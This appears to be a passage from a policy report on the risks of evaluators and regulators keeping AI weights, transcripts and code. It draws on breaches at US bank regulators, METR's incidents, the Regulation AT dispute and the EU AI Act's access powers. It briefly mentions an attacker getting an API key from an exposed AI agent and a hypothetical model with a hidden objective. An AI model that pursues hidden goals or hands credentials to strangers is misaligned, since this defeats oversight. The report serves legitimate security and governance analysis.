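One audit produces far fewer transcripts than that, but an auditor that keeps every transcript from dozens of audits will have a large record of several companies' models working on difficult tasks. To prevent misuse, Hurel and colleagues suggest that contracts prohibit "distillation-style" logging during an evaluation. This could be hard to apply, because an auditor that saves complete transcripts as evidence produces much the same files as someone preparing to train a rival model. A workable rule would probably have to limit how much the auditor keeps and how it may use that material.

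Evaluation results can be dangerous even in small quantities. One page describing how testers got past a filter might help an attacker more than thousands of ordinary conversations. Hurel and colleagues warn that a developer's threat models (its analyses of who might attack and how) could also help an attacker choose a target. Competitors could learn what an unreleased model can do and how quickly its developer is progressing.

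The auditor's own test questions and answers can leak too. A developer could then train its next model on them, either deliberately or by unknowingly collecting them from the web. The model's score would be a poor measure of its ability, and the auditor would have to write a new test. Much of the harm would fall on the auditor and anyone who relied on the scores.

### Use for a new purpose

A retained copy can do harm even if no one steals it. Suppose a government institute obtains a model to test whether it can help with cyberattacks. Anthropic gives outside evaluators models with reduced cyber safeguards for such tests, so that the results reflect what the model can do. An intelligence service might want the same version for its own operations. If the institute used the model through the developer's interface, the developer might notice the new use and could end access. If the institute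 had the weights, the intelligence service could run them on government machines, and the developer would have no logs to check.

An agency that buys AI systems may be tempted to run its test copy for everyday work instead of paying for a license. It could also pass test results to the officials who choose suppliers. Those officials would know much more about the weaknesses of companies that had cooperated with testing than about those that had refused, which would give developers a commercial reason to refuse.

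These concerns are about what a retained copy would make possible, and none is a documented case. Still, a government can change an agency's mission after the agency has collected material, as the US did in 2025 when it refocused its testing center on national security. The agency could then use a copy it acquired for safety research to serve its new mission, unless it had deleted the copy or the law restricted its use.

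Some new uses would be legitimate. After a serious cyberattack, for example, investigators might want to know whether a model tested the previous year could have carried it out. They could ask the developer for access again, which would take longer but would require them to state the new purpose and leave a record of the request. With a retained copy, they could skip the request. Developers who expect agencies to reuse copies may share less in the first place. That would worsen the problem Hurel and colleagues describe, in which developers limit access for security reasons and evaluators lack the information they need.

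### Do old weights stop mattering?

One could object that this exaggerates the danger, because AI models become outdated quickly. If anyone can download an open model that is just as capable, a thief gains little from stealing an old closed one. The retained weights would then be dangerous only until open models caught up, even if the auditor kept them for much longer.

This objection considerably lowers the estimated risk. If open models catch up after a year, five holders who each have a 2% yearly chance of a breach have about a 10% chance of losing the weights while they still matter, rather than 40%. With a lag of six months, the figure is about 5%. But the objection doesn't justify keeping new weights, since the auditor would have to hold them while they are most valuable. At best, it suggests that an auditor who needs to repeat a test could more safely borrow the model again later.

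The lag is also a poor guide to the risk from any particular model. Brundage and colleagues count a system as frontier if its performance is no more than a year behind the best, so a stolen model could still count as frontier for many months. Auditors often receive a model before its release, so the period of risk also includes the time until launch. Open models may match a closed one on general benchmarks before they match it at a specific dangerous task, especially if the open models' developers filtered relevant material out of the training data.

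A model that customers no longer want could still be useful to a terrorist. Anthropic defines its first weapons threshold by whether a model could significantly help people with basic technical training make and use chemical or biological weapons. A model that crosses this threshold remains just as capable when a better one appears. A leaked copy stops adding much danger only when people can get the same help elsewhere, or when society has better defenses against the resulting weapons.

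Methods may keep their value longer than the models built with them. The techniques and design knowledge that improve AI systems are held in source code, documents and people's heads. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) warn in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* that a few lines of code, a short conversation or a glimpse of a screen can be enough to pass some of them on. Techniques can still suddenly lose their value as secrets if a competitor discovers them or a researcher publishes them. Descriptions of weaknesses also lose much of their value when the developer fixes the fault, but they remain useful if later models inherit it.

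Personal data stays sensitive longest. A medical record in a training set can remain sensitive for the rest of the patient's life, even if the model trained on it now seems poor. The weights may also contain some of that information. Hurel and colleagues cite research that recovered part of the training data of GPT-2, an early language model, from the model itself. An auditor might therefore have to delete weights that no competitor would want, because of the personal data the model memorized.

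## How well have regulators and evaluators protected what they held?

The chance that a retained copy leaks depends on who holds it. AI regulators are too new to have much of a record, but bank regulators have long collected confidential documents from the companies they supervise, and intruders have gained access to some of those documents. The shorter record for AI includes two security incidents at METR and the leak of a complete model that Meta had shared with approved researchers.

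### The breach at the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), an independent bureau of the US Treasury, supervises more than 1,000 banks with over $16 trillion in assets, according to Sagalow (2025) of S&P Global. Its examiners ask banks for confidential information, which banks have often sent by email. From about May 2023 until February 2025, an intruder could read the email of about 100 OCC staff.

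The intruder controlled a service account, which is a login meant for software rather than a person. The account had administrator privileges and could open other users' mailboxes. On February 11, 2025, a Microsoft security team warned the OCC of unusual activity between the account and the mailboxes, according to the agency's April letter to bank chief executives (OCC, 2025). The OCC confirmed the intrusion the next day and disabled the account. By then the intruder had had access for about 21 months.

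Hackers gained access to roughly 150,000 emails of US bank regulators, according to a draft letter to Congress cited in *Hackers spied on 100 U.S. bank regulators’ emails for over a year* (Murphy and Bleiberg, 2025). The banks' trade associations later put the number at about 148,000. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) acknowledged that the emails and attachments included highly sensitive information about banks' financial condition.

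What else they contained is less certain. *Banks limit information sharing with regulator after major breach* (Robertson, Bleiberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that banks regularly send the OCC assessments of their own security weaknesses, which would help an attacker. Banks also send it the content of National Security Letters, which are secret government demands for information in terrorism and espionage cases. The Paypers' *Banks restrict data transfers to OCC amid cybersecurity concerns* lists both kinds of material as exposed, but Robertson and colleagues' sources said only that banks send such material and feared that the intruder had seen it.

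The OCC was slow to explain what had happened. In its first public notice, on February 26, the OCC (2025) reported a "limited number" of affected accounts and no sign of any impact on the financial sector. The agency classified the breach as a major incident on April 7 and told Congress the next day. Some banks learned how serious the breach was from the press. In mid-April, the OCC was still working out what the emails contained and whether anyone had put them up for sale, according to American Banker's *OCC unsure if hacked bank data was sold on dark web*.

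The OCC called its program for protecting supervisory data "comprehensive" in a July 2024 report, according to The Stack's *Department of Treasury declares major incident over OCC breach*. By then, the intruder had been reading staff email for more than a year. An agency's description of its own defenses is therefore weak evidence that they work.

The OCC has a separate portal for banks, called BankNet, and a system for transferring large files. Two security firms that investigated the breach found no sign that the intruder had moved from the email system into others. The exposed documents were in staff mailboxes, probably because examiners and banks communicated by email and nobody moved the attachments elsewhere. Lisa Sotto, a lawyer whom Sagalow interviewed, would have expected the OCC to use a more secure archive, though she added that moving everything out of email is extremely difficult.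 An AI regulator could likewise keep a developer's source code in a secure system while an extract from it remains attached to an email between two officials.

### Which banks stopped sending data

JPMorgan Chase and Bank of New York Mellon paused electronic sharing with the OCC. Citigroup, which was under closer supervision because of an OCC order, did not limit what it sent. Robertson and colleagues could not establish what Bank of America, Wells Fargo and Goldman Sachs had done. Two weeks later Sagalow, citing media reports, wrote that Bank of America had also paused some sharing.

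Supervision continued because the OCC's on-site examiners could still see the information they needed. But David Weber, a former special counsel for enforcement at the agency, told Robertson and colleagues that the pause signaled "a fundamental breakdown" of the OCC's authority to examine banks. Carleton Goss, another former OCC lawyer, was more sympathetic to the banks and pointed out to Sagalow that banks also owe confidentiality to other parties.

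The banks did this to a regulator with legal power over them. AI developers that voluntarily let government institutes test their models could withdraw much more easily. After a serious leak, an institute might lose access to every developer's models, including those of companies whose data was safe.

### The trade associations' letter

In June 2025, four trade associations wrote to the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, about security at financial regulators. They were the American Bankers Association, the Bank Policy Institute, the Managed Funds Association and the Securities Industry and Financial Markets Association (SIFMA). They argued that agencies attract attackers because each one holds sensitive information about many companies (SIFMA, 2025).

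The associations wanted regulators to delete the most sensitive information they already held, such as the results of simulated attacks on banks, details of security weaknesses, and plans for acquisitions or for replacing senior executives. Banks would keep such material on their own systems in future, and examiners would read it on site or on bank computers that restrict copying. The associations also asked regulators to notify affected companies within 72 hours of a breach. Banks have 36 hours to report a serious incident to them.

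The last request was to merge examinations so that fewer agencies would collect the same data. The associations reported that banks received an average of 100 information requests before an examination and another 75 to 100 during it, and that a quarter of these requests duplicated those of other agencies.

All four associations represent companies that would benefit from lighter supervision whether or not it made their data safer. The figures on duplicate requests come from a survey of banks' security chiefs by the Bank Policy Institute, which has also used them to argue that the burden of supervision only grows. Regulators were already reducing supervision for other reasons. Anand and Nguyen of Reuters report that the OCC, the Federal Reserve and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau postponed, scaled back or canceled some examinations under the Trump administration, mostly on subjects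 such as climate risk and diversity.

The request to merge examinations deserves more skepticism than the request to store less, because the OCC itself confirmed the breach, while the claim that examiners ask for more than they need comes from the banks. Deleting the documents would also have a drawback for the public. If a bank failed two years after an examination, investigators would want to know what it had told its examiners, and a regulator that had deleted the documents would have to rely on the bank's copies.

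### What the regulators changed

In July 2026, 17 months after the OCC discovered the breach, the three main federal bank regulators agreed on a common approach to "highly sensitive information", such as network diagrams and detailed results of simulated attacks. Under the Federal Reserve, Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation and OCC's *Statement regarding Coordinated Federal Banking Agency Approach* (2026), bank managers tell examiners which documents they consider highly sensitive. Examiners then discuss with them whether the documents qualify and how to protect them. The options include reading the documents on site or on the bank's systems, and accepting a redacted version or a summary.

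The agencies kept the right to copy a document that examiners have read on a bank's system if the examiners decide, with approval from their superiors, that they need it for the supervisory record. The agencies promised only to "consider" ways of collecting and storing less, so the Bank Policy Institute's *BPI Statement on Interagency Supervisory Data Collection Guidance* was generous in welcoming the approach for "making clear that banks can maintain control" of such data.

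They also promised to notify banks of a breach within 72 hours, but their documents differ on when the 72 hours begin. In the Federal Reserve's press release (2026), they begin at discovery. In the joint statement, they begin only once the agency has a reasonable basis to believe that a breach occurred and has determined which banks it affects. The OCC discovered its intruder in February 2025 and by mid-April had still not determined which banks it might need to alert, so under the joint statement the 72 hours might not have begun by then.

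Banks also cannot enforce the promise, because the agencies specified that their statement creates no legal rights. Pape (2026), in *Regulators answered half of banks' data-security asks*, contrasts this with the 36-hour deadline for banks, a codified rule. The agencies did not commit to purging the data they already held or to merging examinations. The American Bankers Association still called the changes "meaningful progress", according to ABA Banking Journal's *Banking agencies promise new approach for handling sensitive information* (2026).

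That month, the industry proposed rules of its own that went further. SIFMA's *Strengthening Sensitive Data Sharing Practices Between Supervised Institutions and Financial Regulators* (2026) recommends that a bank and its regulator agree in writing, before the bank sends any file, on where the regulator will store it, who may see it, how long it will stay there and how it will be disposed of. If they cannot yet set an end date, they should schedule reviews and name someone responsible for disposal. An AI developer and an auditor could adopt these terms almost unchanged. SIFMA lists AI models, their data sources and validation records among the materials that financial regulators often request, and recommends that most of them stay under the bank's control.

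Besides protections for copies, SIFMA proposes that banks not share their most sensitive security material externally at all, including the results of simulated attacks and detailed network diagrams. An examiner who could not see those results would have to take the bank's word for how well its defenses had performed. The three regulators treat the same documents as highly sensitive but still expect to read them. AI developers could cite security to justify a similar refusal, and a good rule on retention would not prevent that.

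### Other breaches at financial agencies

In December 2024, the US Treasury revealed that Chinese state-sponsored hackers had entered its network through an outside supplier. Murphy and Bleiberg report that the hackers reached some unclassified documents and the computer of Janet Yellen, then Treasury secretary. It was not immediately clear whether this breach was connected to the one at the OCC.

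The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which enforces consumer finance law, had a breach in 2023. A later inspector general's report, cited in the trade associations' letter, found that the bureau did not properly limit which employees could see confidential supervisory information. The report also found that the bureau had no defined process for notifying companies after a breach or for deciding on consequences for the employees responsible. These findings suggest the danger came from inside the bureau.

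In June 2026, the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), through which US state insurance regulators set common standards, confirmed a breach. The attacker had used a previously unknown flaw in Oracle's PeopleSoft business software (Poireault, 2026, *US Federal Insurance Regulator Confirms Data Breach Via Oracle Flaw*). Attackers exploited the flaw for 14 days before Oracle published a warning, according to *NAIC confirms PeopleSoft breach as cybercriminals target insurance regulators* (Rosanes, 2026). During those two weeks, even an agency that promptly installed every security update would have been vulnerable.

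In February 2026, an outside researcher acting under the OCC's policy for reporting flaws also got into its BankNet portal and related systems, and explained how. The OCC (2026) fixed the flaw the next day, took the systems offline and examined months of activity logs. It concluded that nobody else had got in during the period it examined and that no data had left the systems. The affected systems included one for large files and one for money-laundering risk. After the email breach, the OCC had asked two security firms to assess BankNet and the large-file system. The firms may have missed the flaw, or the OCC may have introduced it later.

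An audit report urging the FDIC to fix security weaknesses worried risk managers at banks, according to Risk.net's *FDIC security woes make banks sweat over supervisory data*. The article quotes a complaint that banks have to give examiners what they want "without the ability to negotiate data protection measures", though they could do so with a supplier. AI developers are in the same position when a regulator demands material, but they can refuse to sign an evaluator's contract until the protections satisfy them.

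### METR's two incidents

In spring 2026, attackers twice targeted METR's systems while it was studying the most capable internal models at four developers. In August, METR (2026) called both incidents near-misses and said it believed nobody had reached sensitive information.

The first began in March on the personal cloud server of a researcher who had no access to sensitive data. The researcher was running AI agents there behind a web page that should have required a Google login. AI had written the page's code, and when part of it failed, the login check silently switched off, leaving the server open to the internet for several days. An attacker found it and asked one of the agents for its API key, the credential that lets software use a developer's models. The attacker also added their own login to the server so that they could return.

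Over three weeks, the attacker used the key to consume model credits worth about $600,000. The key worked only for models already available to the public, and the developer had given METR the credits for free. METR was slow to notice because its own evaluations use huge amounts of computing and often produce strange errors. It also received no bill, and at the time it could not put a limit on the key. METR has since added spending alerts where it can and now reviews the security of any application that its researchers make public.

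The second incident is closer to the problem of retained copies. In early May, METR received a tip that hackers were targeting it, possibly to get access to frontier models. Around the same time, METR had accidentally exposed a way to query the database behind its public transcript viewer. A bug could let outsiders see unpublished transcripts as well as the published ones they were meant to see. The unpublished transcripts should have come only from public models, but METR had mistakenly stored some from a sensitive category that covers private models and reasoning that developers hide from users.

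An independent security researcher found and reported the bug, and METR took the service offline and paid a reward. The hackers had tested the same service in passing, but METR found no indication that they discovered the bug or read any private data. METR had shut the service down when it first learned of the hackers, then restored it a few days later without noticing the bug. It was somewhat lucky that the hackers did not try the service again.

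Before this, METR already kept sensitive data behind internal barriers and had outside certification of its security controls. The barriers could not protect transcripts that someone had put outside them. METR has since separated its public applications from its internal systems, hired a head of security and made its credentials expire sooner.

### LLaMA and the AI contractors

The LLaMA leak, which Hurel and colleagues recount, is the only case in this record of a model's weights leaking. It shows that vetting recipients helps little if any one of them can pass on the whole model. It is weaker evidence about professional auditors, who usually work in small teams under contract and depend on developers' trust for their next assignment.

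Anthropic's contractors have also failed to control access, as with the unauthorized key and the open folder of fine-tuning guidance. The people involved were already doing work for Anthropic, so neither lapse required a break-in.

### Which breaches would deletion have prevented?

The table sorts the cases by their main cause, but some had more than one cause. For instance, a contractor managed the OCC's email system, so a supplier also had a part in that breach.

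| Cause | Cases | What prompt deletion would have done |
|---|---|---|
| Outside intrusion | OCC email, 2023–2025 | Removed old messages, but not those that arrived while the intruder was watching |
| Outside intrusion | METR's stolen key, March 2026 | Nothing for stored data, which the attacker did not reach; an expiring key might have reduced the loss |
| Supplier | US Treasury, 2024; NAIC, 2026 | Left fewer files within reach, without keeping the attacker out |
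| Insider or approved recipient | LLaMA, 2023; AI contractors' unauthorized key, 2026; probably the CFPB, 2023 | Little for LLaMA, which leaked within weeks, and nothing for the key |
| Misplaced data | METR's transcript database, May 2026; AI contractor's open folder | Prevented the exposure, if someone had known the files were there or had deleted everything in that location |
| Flaw reported before any known theft | OCC's BankNet, February 2026 | Left fewer files at risk |

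Deletion would have achieved less at the OCC than the associations' call for a purge implies. If the agency had automatically deleted every email after 90 days, each mailbox would have held three months of messages instead of several years of them when the intruder arrived in May 2023. But over the next 21 months, the intruder would still have had 90 days to copy each new message. If most of the 148,000 emails arrived after May 2023, which is unclear from public accounts, the rule would have protected few of them. The OCC could have protected more by not receiving the documents at all.

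An AI evaluator can limit its exposure more easily than a bank supervisor, because it usually gets its material during a few weeks of testing, while a supervisor collects documents continuously. If the evaluator deletes the material a month later, an intruder who arrives after that finds none of it. But if the evaluator tests one model after another, an intruder who stays for 21 months would see material from every audit in that time.

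METR's stolen key shows a similar problem with credentials. If the attacker spent the credits at an even rate, a key that expired after a week would have limited the loss to about $200,000. But the attacker could still log in to the server and could easily have stolen a replacement key stored there, so expiry dates work best when someone also notices the intrusion.

Deletion would have been most useful for the misplaced transcripts, but an ordinary deletion rule might have missed them. Clearing the sensitive archive after each project would have left the copies in the other database. To catch them, METR would have needed to delete files by date across all its systems or search regularly for misplaced files.

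### What the record cannot show

These cases do not give the probability of a breach, because nobody has counted how many organizations held comparable material without losing it. Four of the breaches at financial agencies, those at the OCC, the Treasury, the CFPB and the NAIC, occurred or came to light in the four years from 2023 to 2026. If ten agencies held such data throughout, the rate was four breaches in 40 agency-years, or 10% a year for each agency, and if a hundred did, it was 1%. The earlier breach arithmetic assumed 2%, which is between these two rates but is not confirmed by them.

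The record also leaves out every breach that nobody has detected, so an agency that is bad at identifying incidents may appear safer than one that looks for them. Outsiders discovered many of the problems described here. Microsoft found the intruder in the OCC's email, and independent researchers found the flaws in BankNet and in METR's database. METR itself discovered the misuse of its key, but only after the attacker had spent a large sum. In September 2026, the Federal Reserve's inspector general reported weaknesses in how information security incidents are identified and resolved (Volkova, 2026, *Fed watchdog flags gaps in security incident oversight*).

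Organizations also differ in what they disclose. US law required the OCC to tell Congress about its major incident. METR chose to publish two near-misses, after showing its account to several AI companies it works with and making minor wording changes. An evaluator that had similar near-misses but did not disclose them would have a cleaner public record.

A fair comparison between regulators and developers has to recognize that developers are breached too. In October 2026, researchers at Cathedral, a security startup, said their AI agents had entered Anthropic's business systems through third-party software in under 12 hours and reached salary records and internal messages. Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion but said Cathedral had overstated the risk, according to eSecurity Planet's *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems...* (2026). The intrusion exposed some customers' contact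 and account details, but no weights, source code or conversations.

Most of what the financial agencies lost or put at risk was documents, which are easier to steal than model weights because the files are smaller. At two bytes per parameter, the weights of a model with 70 billion parameters fill about 140 gigabytes, and the largest models need far more. A holder that monitors its outgoing traffic is more likely to notice a transfer of that size than the theft of a few emails a day. The bank breaches are therefore probably a better guide to the risks of holding source code, safety reports and descriptions of weaknesses, all of which an official could attach to an email, than to the risks of holding weights.

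## When can a government demand weights or source code?

How much material a public body holds after examining a company depends partly on which legal power it used. Bank supervisors collect documents routinely, which is why so many documents ended up in OCC mailboxes. If the OCC had relied on subpoenas, it would have held fewer documents but also known less about the banks.

The European Commission can already order a developer to give it access to weights and source code. The US government invites developers to take part in voluntary tests. If a developer refused, a federal agency would usually need a subpoena to get its files.

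### Examination and subpoena compared

| | Bank examination | Agency subpoena |
|---|---|---|
| Who starts it | The supervisor, usually every 12 to 18 months | Investigators, often after the agency's leaders authorize them |
| Suspicion needed | None | Little in law, though agencies mostly use subpoenas when they suspect a violation |
| Who sets the scope | Examiners, who can add requests as they go | The agency, in a written list of the material it wants |
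| Who can object | The bank, to the examiners' superiors | The recipient, before a federal judge |
| What it tends to gather | A broad range of documents, through many separate requests | Files on one subject, sometimes in large quantities |

A bank that finds a request excessive has to consider how objecting would affect its relationship with a supervisor it will deal with again next year. The recipient of a subpoena is in a stronger position because it can negotiate over what to hand over or refuse to comply. If it refuses, the agency generally has to ask a federal court to enforce the subpoena, and the recipient can argue there that the demand is too broad or that some of the material is legally privileged.

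An agency could subpoena an AI developer without proof of wrongdoing. In *United States v. Morton Salt* (1950), the Supreme Court held that an agency may investigate merely because it suspects a violation, or even because it wants assurance that there is none. The inquiry must be within the agency's authority, the demand must be reasonably specific, and the material must be relevant to the inquiry. An examiner, by contrast, can demand material without an inquiry.

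### Regulation AT

The closest precedent for source code comes from financial markets. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates US futures trading, wanted to know more about automated trading after the "flash crash" of May 2010. The Dow Jones index lost and recovered 1,000 points within 20 minutes, according to Crowell & Moring's *Flash Crash Fears Subvert Trade Secret Protection of Source Code* (2016).

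In December 2015, the CFTC proposed Regulation Automated Trading, or Regulation AT. Firms that traded by algorithm would have had to keep a "source code repository", with copies of all the code they used and a record of who changed it, when and why. The proposal treated this code like ordinary business records, which CFTC staff can inspect without a subpoena.

The CFTC received 54 letters about the proposal as a whole, and 19 more after a public discussion in June 2016. The revised proposal, CFTC's *Regulation Automated Trading* (2016), summarized the objections to the source code provisions. Firms feared that hackers would steal their code from government servers, and some argued that inspection without a subpoena was unconstitutional. Others doubted that CFTC staff could understand the code. Several pointed out that investigators can't explain a bad trade from code alone, because they also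 need the log files that show what the program did and what might have triggered it. One commenter wondered whether Microsoft would have to let the government inspect Excel's code if a trader built an algorithm in a spreadsheet.

The CFTC replied that some critics had misread the proposal, since it had never intended to gather every firm's code in a central store. But its revised proposal of November 2016 changed the procedure considerably. Firms would keep their code, records of changes and log files for five years. To see any of this, staff would need the commissioners to approve either a subpoena, typically for a suspected violation, or a "special call", for market oversight. The director of the oversight division could then decide how staff would read the code, with options such as visiting the firm, using computers without a network connection, or transferring the files to secure CFTC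 systems.

The revised definition of source code included the "parameters used to carry out the trading", so a firm that traded with a neural network would probably have had to preserve the network's weights as well.

The commissioners approved the revision by two votes to one, according to Markets Media. Giancarlo (2016), in *Statement of Dissent by Commissioner J. Christopher Giancarlo*, argued that an extra vote inside the agency did not protect the owner of the code. The owner could contest the scope, timing and manner of a subpoena, but not of a special call. A special call would be no faster, he argued, since a subpoena also needed a vote of the commissioners. He added that the rule would not stop oversight staff from passing the code to enforcement colleagues, who would otherwise have needed a subpoena to get it.

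Giancarlo also wanted the rule to say what would happen to the code afterward. The CFTC could have promised to read it only at the firm or on offline computers, and to return it after the review. The proposal mentioned both safeguards for reading the code only as options, and it contained no promise to return anything. Giancarlo noted that earlier special calls had led to accidental disclosures of confidential information. A week before the vote, the OCC had revealed that a former employee had copied thousands of files onto two thumb drives before retiring and could not find the drives.

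Giancarlo also feared that other regulators, in the US and abroad, would copy the rule and demand the code behind phones, search engines and self-driving cars. The CFTC never adopted the rule, but the EU still gave itself a similar power over AI.

### The House bills and the withdrawal

While the revised proposal was pending, the House of Representatives tried to settle the matter through legislation. Duffy (2017), in *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 115-2*, proposed a single sentence requiring the CFTC to issue a subpoena before compelling anyone to produce trading source code "or similar intellectual property". The House passed the wider bill by 239 votes to 182 on January 12, 2017, according to the futures industry's trade association, FIA (2017). Skadden's *House Bill to Shake Up CFTC Rulemakings* (2017) concluded that, if enacted, the bill would block the special call.

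Representative Sean Duffy, a Wisconsin Republican, then proposed the same limit for the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock market, in the *Protection of Source Code Act* (2018). The bill would have stopped SEC staff from obtaining code through routine examination requests, or early in an investigation before they could issue subpoenas, according to Proskauer's *U.S. House Bill Aims to Curtail SEC Staff's Ability*. The House passed it that February as part of a larger package. Neither bill became law.

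The CFTC ended the dispute in June 2020, when it voted three to two to withdraw Regulation AT and decided not to pursue any proposal to compel firms to disclose source code without a subpoena. In a statement published with the withdrawal in the Federal Register (2020), Commissioner Brian Quintenz called the earlier plan a "likely unconstitutional" overreach. No court had ruled on that, because the regulation never took effect. The decision doesn't bind later commissioners, who could propose something similar.

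### The case for routine access

The CFTC argued that a market can fail without anyone breaking the law. Investigators use subpoenas mostly to pursue suspected violations, but oversight staff may need to understand why prices collapsed before they know whether anyone is to blame. Recordkeeping and inspection were already central to the agency's supervision of futures markets, and it saw the special call as an extension of that work.

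Better Markets, a group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, told the CFTC that regulators would otherwise face the "impossible task" of reconstructing a manipulative algorithm from market data alone. The Consumer Federation of America (2018) similarly opposed Duffy's SEC bill, arguing that having to issue a subpoena first would hamper the SEC's response to the next flash crash.

Giancarlo's point about the vote weakens the argument from speed, at least for the special call. The argument is stronger for the original 2015 proposal, which would have let staff inspect code without asking the commissioners. Even the Managed Funds Association, which represents hedge funds and objected to a "repository", supported requiring firms to preserve their code and records of changes. If firms must keep the evidence, a regulator loses less by waiting for a subpoena.

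An agency that supervises AI would have a similar reason to want routine access. A model with a hidden objective might break no law and cause no visible accident for months. Outsiders would have little to report, so an agency that waited for a complaint might never open an inquiry. The commenters' advice about log files also applies here, because after an incident a record of what the model did may be more useful than the code that trained it.

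### What the US Constitution limits

The Fourth Amendment, which prohibits unreasonable searches, protects businesses as well as homes. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), hotel owners challenged a city rule that let police inspect guest registers on demand and arrest owners who refused. The Supreme Court struck the rule down because owners could not have a neutral decision-maker review the demand before they had to comply. The Court said that a subpoena owners could contest would have been enough without a warrant, and that officers who feared tampering could guard the register until the hearing.

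A US law that let officials demand weights on the spot and penalized developers that refused would probably fail for the same reason. The CFTC's special call is a harder case because the commissioners would have voted before anyone saw the code. But they were hardly neutral, since they run the agency that wanted it.

The Court allows more in industries it considers "closely regulated". In *New York v. Burger* (1987), police inspected a junkyard without a warrant, under a state law meant to reduce car theft, and wrote down the identification numbers of vehicles and parts. The Court upheld the inspection and set three conditions for such searches:

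- The government must have a substantial interest in regulating the industry.
- Inspections without a warrant must be necessary for the regulation to work.
- The law must tell owners to expect inspections, and must limit their time, place and scope.

In *Patel*, the Court said it had placed only four industries in this category: liquor sales, firearms dealing, mining and automobile junkyards. It refused to add hotels, even though hotels need licenses. AI developers would be hard to add today because the federal government does not license them. If Congress created a detailed system of licenses and inspections, *Burger* might apply. Even then, it would be weaker support for officials who want to take a copy of the whole product, because the police in *Burger* were copying down numbers.

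*Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) concerned secrets that the government already held. Monsanto had given the Environmental Protection Agency research data to register its pesticides, and it objected when a new law let the agency disclose the data and use it to assess competitors' products. The Court held that trade secrets can be property under the Fifth Amendment, so the government may have to pay compensation if it takes them. Whether there was a taking depended on what the government had promised when it received the data. From 1972 to 1978, the law guaranteed confidentiality for data that companies marked as trade secrets, and breaking that guarantee could be a taking. After 1978, the law told companies how the agency might use their data, and they accepted those terms in exchange for registration, so using the data that way was not a taking.

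Weights and unpublished source code would probably count as trade secrets. If an agency accepted them under a written promise of confidentiality and later gave them to a competitor, the developer would have a good claim for compensation, though compensation wouldn't make the weights secret again. The *Monsanto* decision concerned deliberate use and disclosure by officials, so a developer would have a weaker case if hackers stole its weights from the agency.

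These decisions limit only what a government can compel. A developer that volunteers its model for testing has little basis for calling the test an unreasonable search, and its protection depends largely on the terms it signed.

### The European Union's powers

The EU's AI Act splits enforcement between national authorities and the Commission. National market surveillance authorities supervise "high-risk" AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Under the original text of the Act, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 74*, providers must give these authorities full access to the documentation and the training, validation and testing data they need for their tasks. Where appropriate, providers can give this access remotely, with security safeguards.

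Source code has more protection. An authority must make a reasoned request, and it can have access only if both of these conditions hold:

- It needs the code to assess whether the system meets the Act's requirements for high-risk systems.
- It has exhausted the tests and checks it can make from the provider's data and documents, or these have proved insufficient.

Under Article 74, an authority investigating a hiring system for bias would have to examine the system's decisions and training data before it could demand source code. This order fits the evidence on audits, since fairness tests rarely depend on code. But it makes training data, which may contain thousands of people's personal details, easier to obtain than the company's source code. Article 74 doesn't mention weights.

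Industry has tried to narrow these powers. In February 2026, while the EU was preparing to amend the Act, the technology trade association DIGITALEUROPE asked lawmakers to make a list of obligations more proportionate, including source code access (*AI omnibus*, 2026).

The Commission supervises general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. It can first request documents and information under Article 91 of the AI Act. If these are not enough to judge whether the developer complies with the Act, it can evaluate the model itself under Article 92. It can also evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks, meaning dangers serious enough to affect the EU as a whole, particularly after an alert from its scientific panel. In either case, the Commission may request access through an interface or other technical means, "including source code". The request must state its legal basis, purpose,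 reasons and deadline, and the fines for refusing.

When the Commission investigates systemic risk, Article 92 does not require it to try other means before seeking a frontier developer's code. The Commission can therefore get that code more easily than a national authority can get the code of a hiring system. The 2026 amendments to the Act seem to have left Article 92 unchanged, since the Commission's consolidated text of July 27 marks no edits to it.

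Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), "access" may include source code, model weights, the computers that host the model, and the ability to inspect and change the model's internal state while it runs. It can extend to everything the developer's own employees can reach. The access must be appropriate to the purpose of the evaluation, and each decision must specify the technical means and conditions. These procedural rules entered into force on August 10, 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

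The regulation does not specify whether access to weights includes taking a copy, so each decision would have to settle that. The Commission can also require a developer to disable logging of the Commission's access, as far as this is necessary to protect the evaluation. This is reasonable, because a developer that can watch the tests can learn what the evaluators are looking for. But the logs might be the developer's only evidence of whether someone copied the weights, which makes it more important to settle whether copying is allowed. A better arrangement might hide the content of the Commission's queries while still recording how much data leaves the system.

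A developer can challenge a Commission decision in the EU's courts, but this does not automatically suspend the decision, so the developer might have to provide access while the case continues. Under the new rules, it can also object that an outside expert is not independent or not qualified.

### The US voluntary framework

On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed an executive order on AI and cybersecurity. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), agencies develop a classified benchmark of cyber capabilities under the order, and a model that meets a secret threshold becomes a "covered frontier model". The government then asks the developer for access for up to 30 days before the model goes to a first group of trusted partners. The director of the National Security Agency sets the threshold and decides which models meet it.

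The Federation of American Scientists objects to this combination of roles and proposes that federally funded research centers serve as independent assessors. An independent assessor could catch errors, but it would be another organization that might hold material from the tests.

The order disclaims any power to create a licensing requirement, according to Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses*. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) calls the system "voluntary in form" but notes that the order builds extensive machinery around it. Stanciuc's *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (2026) reported that the White House had completed the framework by early August.

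Many terms of the Trump administration's AI testing framework are secret. In September, the administration reached an agreement with the Protect Democracy Project, a nonprofit that had sued for records under the Freedom of Information Act. The administration later declined to produce key documents about the framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Outsiders therefore can't check whether "access" means an account on the developer's servers or a set of files.

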